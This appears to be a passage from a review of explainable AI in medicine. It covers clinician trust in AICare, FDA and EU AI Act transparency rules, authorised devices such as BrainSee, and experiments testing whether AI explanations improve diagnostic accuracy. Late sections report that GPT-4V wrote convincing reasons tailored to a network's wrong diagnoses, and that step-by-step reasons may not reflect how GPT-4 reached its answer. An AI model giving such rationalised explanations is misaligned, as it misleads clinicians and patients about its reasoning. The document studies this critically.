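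Senior clinicians checked more, inspecting points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as junior clinicians. With AICare, seniors took 18 seconds longer per case than without it, while juniors took 36 seconds less. Among the eight clinicians with accuracy results, correct assessments rose from 14 to 20 out of 25 for seniors and fell from 11 to 9 out of 15 for juniors. Across the whole study, juniors' confidence rose more than seniors'. This pattern is concerning but not established, because the timing and accuracy results include only three juniors.

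Seeing the reasons could also destroy trust. One chief physician openly distrusted AICare after it gave cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function, a high importance that contradicted conventional medical knowledge. Another described a summary that flagged digestive disease in a patient whose record had a zero for it. "When the conclusion contradicts clinical common sense, the doctor cannot trust it," this physician said. Zhu and colleagues call such contradictions fatal to trust, although the average trust score was still 5.2 out of 7.

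The two errors call for different responses. The doctor could confirm from the record that the digestive disease was a clear mistake. But the language model made it while writing the summary, and a separate model had calculated the risk, so the risk may have been sound. The cystatin C score is harder to judge because AICare takes its importance scores from attention weights, which may not match how much each result changed the prediction. The model could have been wrong, the score could have misrepresented how the model used the marker, or the marker could have been informative for that patient.

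Another doctor had the opposite reaction when surprised by the weight AICare gave to sodium and parathyroid hormone, which this doctor did not usually focus on. The doctor said it "opened up my thinking" and would prompt them to look at the literature.

### What-if changes, edited models and similar patients

Zhu's team plans to let doctors change a laboratory value and see how the predicted risk changes. One good use would be to check whether ordinary measurement error matters. Suppose a repeat of Mrs Berg's p-tau217 test would usually fall within 0.05 pg/mL of the first result, and her model gives the test a weight of 4.6 per pg/mL. Her log-odds could change by 0.23 in either direction, so her probability would lie between 76% and 84%. If her doctor would order a PET scan at either probability, the blood test doesn't need to be repeated. The new prediction is less reliable for large changes,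 because the training data may include no patient with a similar scan and a much lower p-tau217.

Editing the model itself is a bigger step because it affects every later patient. PANIC's developers, for example, could flatten its age curve below 55 so that a mistyped age could no longer dominate the sum.

He and colleagues tested a simple way to edit their skin model. Software used four labelled photographs per diagnosis from the new collection to find the concepts that behaved differently there. It switched off the misleading ones and doubled the scores of useful ones that had become too weak. Accuracy on the new collection rose from 65.7% to 70.3%, and accuracy on the old one fell by less than a point. With a different image network and the same number of photographs, the gain was only 1.3 points. Readers can no longer treat a doubled score as the probability that the finding is present.

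Software can also retrieve similar past patients, but there is little evidence that this helps people decide. In one of the tests that Fok and Weld list, people sorted images with the help of a model and the closest matches from its training data. They did better than either people alone or the model alone, but so did people who saw only the model's answer and confidence. In another test, people who worked with a model and saw heatmaps and prototypes did not do better than both.

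The doctor could check that the retrieved patients were similar to Mrs Berg in age and blood results. It would be much harder to see whether their scans resembled hers in a way that matters for amyloid. A handful of patients is also weak evidence. If four out of five had amyloid, the true rate among such patients could plausibly be from about 30% to 99%.

### Time, and experts who are wrong

Checking takes time that a busy clinic may not have. Fok and Weld warn that interactive explanations often take more time and effort than static ones, and can strengthen a user's biases. AICare added a modest 18 seconds for senior clinicians, but they were working without interruptions in a quiet office. Software made the changes in the correction experiments by Lai, Verghese and Thapa, so those experiments don't show how long a doctor would need. If checking one finding took ten seconds, checking all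 34 in the ovarian model would take nearly six minutes per patient.

A model could therefore suggest which findings to check first. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) used a set of small decision trees to imitate the last part of a concept model and rank groups of up to three concepts. On bird photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds, correcting seven of these groups gave the same accuracy as correcting 30 with the usual weighted sum. On news articles and restaurant reviews, ranking concepts by the weighted sum did worse than picking them at random.

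Most of these experiments also assume that the expert is right, but in practice an override helps only if the doctor judges the finding better than the detector does. Suppose a detector is right about a finding for 90% of patients and a doctor for 80%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree about 26 of every 100 patients, and the detector will be right about 18 of those and the doctor about 8. A doctor who overrides every time they disagree will therefore introduce about twice as many errors as they correct. If the doctor is right for 90% of patients and the detector for 80%, the same policy will correct about twice as many errors as it introduces.

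A hospital can find out which situation it is in by comparing both with an expert panel on each finding in a few hundred scans. The software should also keep the original prediction next to the corrected one. If Mrs Berg's radiologist overrides the hippocampus finding and the figure falls from 80% to 55%, her doctor can see that the PET scan decision now depends on one person's reading, and ask a second radiologist to look.

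## What do regulators require clinicians to be able to check?

Regulators mostly require developers to describe a system as a whole: its purpose, the data it needs, its test results and the situations in which it may fail. Neither American nor European device rules clearly require a reason for each prediction from a model that analyses scans. The closest provision is in American law, which exempts some software from device regulation if a professional can check the basis of its advice, but software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify.

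### The American exemption

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software meant to help diagnose or treat disease. In 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the four conditions, all of which the software has to meet:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from another measuring system, such as a heart trace.
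2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a treatment guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for those recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

These conditions are law, but the FDA's interpretation of them is guidance. In that guidance, "should" means recommended, not required, and a developer may satisfy the law in another way.

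### When one of the inputs is a scan

The FDA treats any software that takes a medical image as an input, and has a medical purpose, as a device. The American College of Radiology notes that the 2026 guidance kept this long-standing position. A blood result is different, because the FDA counts a single finished value as medical information. Applied to software that estimates Mrs Berg's chance of having amyloid, the FDA's interpretation gives roughly this:

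| What the software receives | Can the exemption apply? |
|---|---|
| Age, memory score and p-tau217 result | Possibly |
| The same, plus a radiologist's written report of a shrunken hippocampus | Possibly |
| The same, plus a hippocampal volume from a separately authorised program | Possibly |
| The same, plus the MRI scan itself | No |
| The raw signal from the laboratory's p-tau217 analyser | No |

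The third and fourth rows could describe the same calculation. If one program measures the hippocampus and also estimates the chance of amyloid, the measuring makes it a device. If a separate authorised program does the measuring, the software that uses the result might be exempt. The FDA still has to authorise the measuring program, so the image analysis is reviewed in both cases.

One of the FDA's examples is close to Mrs Berg's case. It is software that proposes a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, based on their diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and preferences. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for this software unless it also analyses PET scans.

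That example also involves the third condition, which the FDA thinks software fails if it gives one specific answer instead of options to consider. However, the FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It applies the same policy to a program that predicts the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it still oversees a program that predicts them for the next 24 hours. A table-only version of Mrs Berg's model could probably benefit from this policy, though it would be less secure than an exemption in law.

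Making a combined model readable does not qualify it for the exemption. PANIC shows a doctor every contribution in its sum, but it would still count as a device because it takes a PET scan as input. This is reasonable, since PANIC still uses a network to measure the scan. But as a result, the only American rule built around a clinician's ability to check a model's reasoning does not cover the models that are hardest to check.

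### What a professional should be able to review

For software that could be exempt, the FDA recommends giving the professional four kinds of information:

- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is meant for
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good they have to be
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested it, with enough about the data for a doctor to judge whether the patients resemble their own
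- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected values

Much of this matches what clinicians asked for in interviews. The last item would cover Mrs Berg's missing APOE result. The FDA also thinks a doctor should be able to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, even if the algorithm is complex or a trade secret. It warns against overloading the reader and suggests putting the most relevant information first and making more detail available.

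One example of software that fails the fourth condition reads a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report but not the mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and its labelling describes its purpose, users, patients and outputs. The FDA would still regulate it as a device because of a combination of three problems. The doctor can't tell which facts the software took from the record, can't see whether the developers tested it on separate and varied data, and gets no information about the key variables behind the recommendation.

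The third reason comes close to requiring an explanation of each prediction, but it is only guidance about who qualifies for an exemption. A developer who doesn't want to show the key variables can apply for FDA authorisation instead.

The examples that pass are mostly easier to check than a prediction like Mrs Berg's. One program suggests treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match the criteria in published guidelines, which a doctor can look up. No such guideline sets how much weight her blood test should have in the prediction. A program for chronic lung disease, which uses a patient's age and daily steps, is a closer comparison. It shows the date of the measurement, compares the patient with similar people in its database and warns if many days of data are missing.

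The FDA does not recommend testing whether the displayed variables drove the prediction, so a list of Shapley values could look like adequate disclosure even if it contained the phantom attribution that Kamalov found. A hospital would have to ask the developer about phantom attribution separately.

The FDA does not think software for urgent decisions can meet the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a computer's suggestion, which it expects to be worse in an emergency. A program that predicted stroke outcomes in the first hour would therefore fail the fourth condition even if it did not use a CT scan. According to the National Law Review, the FDA used to treat urgency mainly as a reason to fail the third condition and now weighs it under the fourth, though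 the practical result for a stroke model is much the same.

### What authorised devices have to disclose

The FDA may require a device it authorises to meet special controls, which are binding conditions for every device of that type. These controls become part of the published regulations, as in a June order by the FDA (2026) on machine-learning software that takes measurements from medical images.

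The FDA's 2024 order for Sepsis ImmunoScore sets detailed requirements. The software estimates a patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) within 24 hours, using up to 22 entries from the patient's health record and no images. The developer must show users the information they need to interpret the score. The labelling must describe the inputs and outputs, the patients in the development and test data, the test results, groups for whom the software may work less well, and situations in which it may not perform as expected. The developer must also test what happens when inputs are missing, check that intended users can interpret the results, and have a procedure for telling users how well the software is currently performing.

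None of this requires the software to show which of the 22 entries raised a patient's score. A developer could comply by providing a well-labelled risk category without giving reasons for it.

The rules for image software are similar. The FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) requires labelling to describe situations in which a device may fail, such as poor image quality in certain groups of patients, and to include a detailed summary of the device's tests. The FDA's 2025 order for ArteraAI Prostate, which predicts the spread of prostate cancer and death from it within ten years, again requires information on inputs, outputs, interpretation and likely failures, but not reasons for each result.

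ArteraAI Prostate also shows why a list of inputs matters. A version sold in Europe combines biopsy images with the tumour's stage, a blood test and the patient's age, according to Sectra's *ArteraAI Prostate Biopsy Assay*. The version that the FDA authorised uses only the images. Laboratory staff can still enter clinical data, but the software only prints them in the report and does not use them for the prediction, according to the FDA's public summary. A doctor who saw the blood result next to the risk could easily assume that the risk already allowed for it, and so give the blood result too little weight. This is the opposite of the double counting that Mrs Berg's doctor risks.

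In the same summary, the estimated ten-year risk of the cancer spreading was 9.0% for African American patients in the software's low-risk category and 2.9% for other patients in that category. The 9.0% estimate is very uncertain because the study included only 72 African American patients. But a doctor advising an African American patient in the low-risk category would want to know that his risk might be higher than that of other patients in it.

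### BrainSee, a device that combines a scan with clinical data

BrainSee is an authorised device that combines brain volumes from an MRI scan with age, sex and scores from memory and behaviour tests, inputs much like Mrs Berg's. It helps doctors judge how likely a patient is to develop Alzheimer's dementia within five years. It is for people aged 55 to 95 with amnestic mild cognitive impairment, a measurable loss of memory that leaves daily life largely intact. Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, has published a copy of the FDA's summary.

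The output is a score from 0 to 100. Above 50, the patient looks more like past patients who developed dementia, and below 50 more like those who did not. The score measures similarity, so 80 does not mean an 80% chance of dementia. When 15 doctors tried the software in a simulated clinic, most completed all eight critical tasks, but three errors involved a user misunderstanding either the output or what the device was for.

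The developer tested BrainSee on past data from 198 patients at 27 North American sites. It correctly identified 86 of the 118 who developed dementia (73%) and 77 of the 80 who did not (96%). The summary describes several weaknesses in the study. About 90% of the patients were white and only seven were Black, so the FDA required a further study once the device was on sale. The analysis also left out 209 patients who met the entry criteria but had no clear outcome, mostly because they had not completed five years of follow-up. They outnumbered the patients analysed and may have differed from them.

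Doctors can use these figures to judge how reliable a result is for their own patients. In the study, where 60% of patients developed dementia, a score above 50 was right 97% of the time and a score below 50 was right 71% of the time. If only 30% of a clinic's patients went on to develop dementia, and the device had the same sensitivity and specificity, both figures would be about 89%, making a low score more reliable than in the study and a high score less reliable.

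The reported results cover only the complete device. They include no comparison with the memory scores alone, so a doctor can't tell how much the MRI scan adds.

Two public summaries show that a summary can contain the most important facts about a device and still give a doctor no way to check one patient's result except by checking the inputs. Two summaries are too few to show what authorised devices disclose in general.

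### The joint transparency principles

In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's MHRA published shared principles for medical devices that use machine learning. The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* defines transparency as how clearly developers communicate appropriate information about a device. That information includes the device's "logic", meaning how it reached a result. Explainability is how well a person can understand an explanation of that logic.

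The three regulators consider it valuable to share a device's logic when it is "available and easily understood", so a developer whose network can't be interpreted has little to do on this point. They are firmer about disclosing known biases, ways the device can fail, gaps in the data and confidence intervals for its outputs. They also suggest timely warnings, such as when an input has certain features.

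All of this is voluntary. The regulators offer the principles as considerations, and a clinician can't insist on any of them.

*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA aims to finalise its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices within the 2027 fiscal year and to draft guidance on generative AI. In August the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to assess and monitor generative AI devices. This could eventually affect models that generate written explanations.

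### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on high-risk systems in addition to those in the existing medical device rules. An AI medical device is high-risk if the device rules require an independent body to assess it, as they do for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Mrs Berg's model would almost certainly be high-risk. Under the Act, the independent body can check both sets of requirements together, and the developer can combine the paperwork.

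Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits. They must also describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and interpret, ignore or override its output.

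Unlike the joint principles, these duties are legally binding, but they don't require a heatmap, a Shapley value or any other explanation of individual predictions. How much explanation a doctor needs to "interpret" an output is debatable. A developer could reasonably argue that good instructions and a well-tested risk score are enough.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but it generally doesn't cover medical devices. It applies to most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and sorting emergency patients. Medical devices are high-risk under a different annex, so the right would normally apply to a device only if it also served a listed use, as an emergency triage tool might. The person affected by a decision can ask the hospital about the AI's role in it, but the article doesn't entitle a doctor to an explanation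 from the developer.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In a December 2025 plan to simplify the device rules, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Articles 13 and 14 would not apply directly. If that becomes law, European clinicians will depend on the device rules, and any AI requirements the Commission adds to them, for the information those articles require.

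## Do explanations make clinicians more accurate?

Explanations sometimes make clinicians more accurate, but the effect varies widely between experiments. Adding an explanation to a prediction had effects ranging from a gain of about 7 percentage points in accuracy to a loss of about 8, and several of these differences could be due to chance. There is little evidence that explanations keep clinicians from being misled by wrong predictions.

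### Separating the explanation from the prediction

Some tests, including the test of AICare, compare clinicians working alone with clinicians who get both a prediction and an explanation. Suppose clinicians are right 60% of the time alone, 70% with only a prediction, and 72% with both. A test without the prediction-only group would show a gain of 12 points, although the explanation added only 2.

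A useful test also includes wrong predictions. If a model is right for a share *a* of patients, then

change in accuracy = *a* × (gain when it is right) − (1 − *a*) × (loss when it is wrong)

An explanation might persuade doctors to accept whatever the model predicts. If it raised their accuracy by 5 points when the model is right and lowered it by 5 points when the model is wrong, their overall accuracy would still rise by 3 points with a model that is right 80% of the time. Accuracy can therefore rise even if doctors get no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

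*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that is hard to interpret for both reasons. Twenty physicians, half of them lung cancer specialists, each predicted whether immunotherapy would control the disease in 10 past patients. They first used clinical and blood data, with images when available, then repeated the task with a model's prediction and its Shapley values. The model had only the clinical and blood data.

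Physicians' accuracy rose from 57% to 65% with the model, but always answering "yes" would have been equally accurate, because the treatment had controlled the disease in 65 of the 100 patients. With the model, physicians identified more of the patients who benefited (87% instead of 72%) and slightly fewer of those who didn't. They adopted 74.5% of the model's correct suggestions, but specialists also adopted 72.2% of the incorrect ones, and non-specialists 63.6%. Nobody received predictions without Shapley values, so the test didn't measure the separate effect of those values.

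The table compares six experiments that tested advice with and without an explanation. Jabbour and colleagues published the first in *JAMA* in 2023, and The Hospitalist summarised it. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested marks drawn on chest X-rays. The neurosurgeon study comes from a 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) tested people who score sleep recordings. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) and *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations written by language models.

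Unless noted otherwise, changes are in percentage points compared with working without AI. A dash means the result covers right and wrong advice together.

| Experiment | Clinicians | Model's data | Clinicians' data | Change in accuracy | When the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Chest X-ray | X-ray, symptoms, examination, laboratory results | Bare prediction +2.9; with heatmap +4.4 | Biased model −11.3; with heatmap −9.1 |
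| Gaube and colleagues | 222 physicians | Prepared advice, labelled as AI or human | Chest X-ray, short history | Compared with unmarked advice: 5.7% better for non-radiologists, 3.4% for radiologists | Not tested |
| Neurosurgeon study | 35 neurosurgeons | Brain MRI | Brain MRI | Bare prediction +5.2; with heatmap +6.0 | – |
| Kraft and colleagues | 8 sleep scorers | Overnight recording | Overnight recording | Compared with bare predictions: score about 30% higher when used for review | – |
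| Xu and colleagues | 153 primary care physicians | Skin photograph | Skin photograph | Bare prediction +25.8; with written reasons +17.7 | Changed by about 2 points or less |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | CT or MRI, short case description | CT or MRI, short case description | Short answer +5.0; list of five +2.5; step-by-step reasons +12.2 | Radiologists followed 25–31% of short answers, 63–80% of lists, 30% of step-by-step answers |

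### The first large experiments

Jabbour's team asked hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to assess nine patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were to be the cause. They assessed two patients without help, six with a model's predictions and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. According to Miliard, in *JAMA research*, the predictions came from a standard model for three of the six patients and from a deliberately biased one for the other three. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the X-ray.

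One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, reports that its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Jabbour expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly and ignore it, but their accuracy fell from 73% by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them. The difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance. Without heatmaps, most of the loss came from diagnosing diseases that patients didn't have.

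To benefit from such a heatmap, a clinician has to notice that it highlights bone, realise that bone density can reveal age, and conclude that the model is using age as a shortcut. That is a lot to expect, especially as Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants didn't know models could be systematically biased. Ribs also overlap the lungs on a chest X-ray, so a highlighted patch over bone may look as if it is over lung.

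The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy much more than the standard one raised it. If a model behaved like the standard one for 80% of patients and like a biased one for the other 20%, clinicians shown its predictions without explanations would be almost exactly as accurate as they were alone (0.8 × 2.9 − 0.2 × 11.3 = 0.06 points).

Gaube's experiment gave a more favourable result. Physicians reviewed eight chest X-rays, each with a brief patient history and a suggested diagnosis, and some X-rays had a mark showing where the condition was visible. The analysis covered only six cases, because one X-ray was normal and had nothing to mark, and a technical fault removed the marks from another. The marks helped doctors in internal and emergency medicine, who then did about as well as radiologists. The radiologists improved less, and their improvement could be due to chance, although the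 marks seemed to help them considerably with the hardest case.

Marks like these are useful because a doctor can check the marked spot for the finding. They show where a disease is visible, but not what a model used to detect it. All the advice in the experiment was correct, so a doctor who accepted every suggestion would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore did not test whether marks help doctors reject bad advice.

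*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation. In the study, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays, each with the patient's history and advice from a simulated AI. Some explanations pointed to an area of the X-ray, while others showed similar images from earlier patients. According to Kraft and colleagues, pointing to an area led to higher accuracy and made radiologists more receptive to the advice.

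This supports pointing to part of the image over showing similar cases, but it doesn't show that either is better than no explanation. Being more receptive to advice is also a risk when the advice is wrong. In a press release from RSNA, the radiology society that published the study, senior author Paul Yi warned radiologists against relying too much on a computer that is not always right.

### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

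The best evidence that explanations can help comes from Spitzer's experiment. Radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience each diagnosed the same 20 cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, and each had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

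One group worked alone, and the other three received advice from GPT-4, a language model given the same text and images. One of these groups got a short answer, another got a list of five possible diagnoses with comments, and the third got a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. The step-by-step group was 12.2 points more accurate than the group working alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). It was also 7.2 points more accurate than the short-answer group, but that interval ran from 0.3 to 14.2, so the true advantage could be tiny.

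Part of this advantage probably came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 for a different kind of explanation also changed its diagnoses. The step-by-step version was right in 80% of cases, the short answer in 75% and the first diagnosis on the list in 65%. In one case, a 59-year-old woman had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years, and more masses in her liver. The step-by-step version correctly identified melanoma of the eye that had spread, but the list of five diagnoses did not include melanoma.

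The step-by-step version was right in one more case out of 20 than the short answers. Radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time, so that extra case could explain up to about 4.5 of the 7.2 percentage points (5% × 90%).

Spitzer's team tried to adjust for the difference in two ways, with conflicting results. In a statistical model that accounted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasons as with short answers. The team then compared only cases in which all three versions were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy in those cases was 77.6% for radiologists working alone, 89.6% with short answers, 94.0% with step-by-step reasons and 95.8% with the list. The step-by-step reasons had no significant advantage. However, the percentages suggest that only eight cases were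 left and that they were easy, which would make a difference hard to detect.

The advantage over working alone also shrank from 12.2 to 4.6 points when the team adjusted for the time radiologists spent, the length of the advice and the length of their answers. This adjustment may remove some of the explanation's real benefit, because an explanation can hardly help without adding words and reading time. The step-by-step advice averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the short answers. The 4.6 points are therefore better seen as a cautious estimate of the effect.

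Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed 30.4% of wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasons, about the same as with short answers (25.0% when the explanation was correct and 30.6% when it wasn't). The difference was clearer for correct advice, which they followed 91% to 94% of the time with step-by-step reasons and 81% to 90% with short answers. Compared with short answers, the reasons seem to have made correct advice more convincing without helping radiologists spot wrong advice.

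The list of five diagnoses did worst, even though it resembles how doctors normally consider several possibilities. When its first suggestion was wrong, radiologists still chose it in 63% to 80% of cases. Spitzer's team suggests that a list of five options looks complete, so doctors stop considering others. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so radiologists working with the model did not outperform the model alone.

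### Skin photographs in primary care

In Xu's experiment, the prediction alone helped primary care physicians at least as much as any explanation. The physicians had practiced for an average of six years. Each saw 12 photographs of skin conditions, without the patient's age or history, and entered up to three possible diagnoses. A neural network suggested a diagnosis, and the team chose the images so that the network would be right about 79% of the time.

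Each physician received one of four kinds of help: the prediction with the network's confidence, a heatmap, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. Without help, physicians ranked the correct diagnosis first 11.5% of the time. AI help added 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was 25.8 points when physicians saw the prediction and confidence, and 17.7 when they saw written reasons, but this difference could easily be due to chance, so neither was clearly better.

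When the study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Zewe reported in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians had caught the AI's errors. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, but physicians who start at 11.5% have little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the network's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. A better test is how often clinicians adopt the wrong suggestion, which Spitzer's team measured.

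Xu and colleagues also tested 623 people without medical training, who distinguished melanoma from harmless moles correctly 69.7% of the time without AI. Wrong predictions lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points when shown alone and by 21.1 points when shown with written reasons. Correct predictions raised it by 8.6 points alone and by 13.4 points with written reasons. The written reasons therefore seem to have made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. These participants were not clinicians, but their results show that an explanation can increase both the benefit and the harm of advice.

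The team also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Because both groups did the same task, this difference is better evidence that expertise offers some protection than the physicians' nearly unchanged accuracy is.

### Who should answer first?

Xu's team compared showing physicians an AI's suggestion immediately with showing it only after they had made a diagnosis. Some physicians diagnosed each photograph alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. Others saw the suggestion from the start, gave an answer, and reconsidered it after the software hid the suggestion.

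Final accuracy was about the same in both groups. But when the AI's answer was wrong, physicians and people without medical training both did worse if they saw it first. Seeing the AI's answer first also increased the share of physicians whom the team called deferential, meaning they were right only on images where the AI was right. The largest increase, 19 percentage points, was among physicians who received written reasons.

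That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the 153 physicians were divided among four kinds of help and two orders. Each group had only about 19 people, so a rise of 19 points is about four people. The label "deferential" is also crude. Each physician saw about 2.5 images with wrong advice, so someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of getting all of those images wrong and could be labeled deferential.

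Zewe reports that it may be better to make users commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's suggestion. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions made doctors more accurate if given before the doctors had formed a first hypothesis, but did little afterwards. The two findings are compatible because an early suggestion has more influence, which helps when the suggestion is right and harms when it is wrong.

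Kraft's study suggests that explanations may be most useful when clinicians review work they have already done. Eight professionals marked arousals, which are brief disturbances of sleep, in overnight recordings of brain waves and other signals. They worked by hand, with AI predictions alone, or with predictions and an explanation. They used the AI either from the start or to review marks they had already made. When they used it for review, their median score for finding individual arousals was about 30% higher with explanations than with predictions alone.

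Both the explanations and the review took extra time, and most participants preferred to have help from the start because it was faster. The result is promising, but it comes from only eight people. Besides the signals that had influenced the AI, the explained version showed information such as the AI's confidence and the cut-off for marking an arousal, either of which could have caused the improvement. The team also found that AI help beat unaided scoring, but it judged the results by the same clinical standard used to train the AI, which favours anyone who follows the AI's suggestions.

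To answer first, Mrs Berg's doctor would write down a rough probability of amyloid before seeing the model's estimate of 80%. This takes a few seconds. If the doctor had written 30%, the gap would be a reason to look at the evidence again, and the record would show how far the model had changed the doctor's mind.

### Why the results differ

Task difficulty explains part of the variation. Xu's physicians were usually wrong on their own, so a mostly accurate list of suggestions helped them a great deal even without explanations. The neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% with the prediction alone. With a heatmap added, they were right 88.5% of the time, or about seven more correct answers out of 875. They saw the heatmap after reading the same scans alone and with the prediction, so an extra look at the scan could account for a difference that small.

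Expertise matters too, but not always in the same direction. The benefit of marks on X-rays was clearer for non-radiologists than for radiologists, probably because radiologists could already find most of the abnormalities. In Spitzer's study, step-by-step reasons helped more and less experienced radiologists to a broadly similar degree. In Prelaj's study, the lung cancer specialists adopted more of the wrong suggestions than the non-specialists did. Knowing a disease well doesn't necessarily help clinicians spot a wrong prediction about the future, since the patient's data may contain nothing that reveals the mistake.

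The experiments also tested very different kinds of explanation. A mark on an X-ray gives a doctor a place to check. The reasons in Spitzer's study mentioned facts such as the liver masses and the years of blindness, which a radiologist could compare with the case description. With a heatmap over bone, the clinician has to guess why the model used that area. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when people can use them to verify an answer, although none of the six experiments was designed to test it.

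In Xu's study, GPT-4V wrote explanations for predictions that a separate network had made, including the wrong ones. When the network called one harmless mole melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation said the mole's two halves didn't match, which is a recognised warning sign. To someone without medical training, this would sound like an observation, but GPT-4V was fitting its description to the diagnosis it had been given.

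Even the step-by-step reasons in Spitzer's study may not describe how GPT-4 reached its answer. In the paper's printed example, the diagnosis comes before the reasons. A language model writes its text in order, so those written reasons can't have led to the diagnosis. Radiologists did better with this kind of text, but the experiment doesn't show that they benefited from knowing how the model worked.

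Researchers could test directly whether an explanation's content helps clinicians by giving some of them a false explanation of the same length and style, without changing the prediction. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used this design for insulin doses, shuffling the contributions among the patient's features without telling the doctors. If clinicians did equally well with true and shuffled explanations, the content could not be what helped them.

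Whether a persuasive explanation helps overall depends on the model's accuracy. In Xu's study of people without medical training, written reasons increased the gain from right predictions by 4.8 points and the loss from wrong ones by 6.5 points. If people reacted the same way to other models, written reasons would be better than a bare prediction only when the model was right more than about 58% of the time. Xu's model was right on 83% of the images these people saw, so written reasons were better overall than a bare prediction.

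Both Xu and Spitzer used versions of GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed. Spitzer's team collected its data in late 2025 with a version from early 2024. Following a more accurate model's advice should be safer on average. But its remaining mistakes might come with more persuasive arguments, and clinicians who seldom see a mistake might stop checking for them. The GPT-4 results can't show which effect would be larger.

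### Models that combine images with clinical data

None of the six experiments tested explanations from a model that takes a scan and a table of clinical data, as Mrs Berg's does. Spitzer's comes closest, because GPT-4 had both images and a written case description. In Jabbour's experiment, the clinicians had laboratory results, but the heatmaps covered only the X-ray. A clinician could see which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model's prediction, but not whether a blood result that pointed to a different diagnosis had any effect on it.

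At least one published trial has tested doctors with a model that combines images and clinical data. In *Diagnosing Solid Lesions in the Pancreas With Multimodal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 12 endoscopists from nine Chinese centres (two experts, four senior and six novices) diagnosed pancreatic lesions with and without AI predictions. They had clinical information and images from endoscopic ultrasound, which uses a probe inside the digestive tract. One model used the ultrasound images, and another, called joint-AI, also used the clinical information. The patients came to two hospitals in the first half of 2023, after the developers had finished training the models, which makes the test fairer than one that reuses patients from the training period.

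In a second trial, now under way, Prelaj's team is testing physicians with a version of its lung cancer model that also uses images. Adding images improved the model during development but did not consistently improve it in independent patients, so the physicians may not gain much from them.

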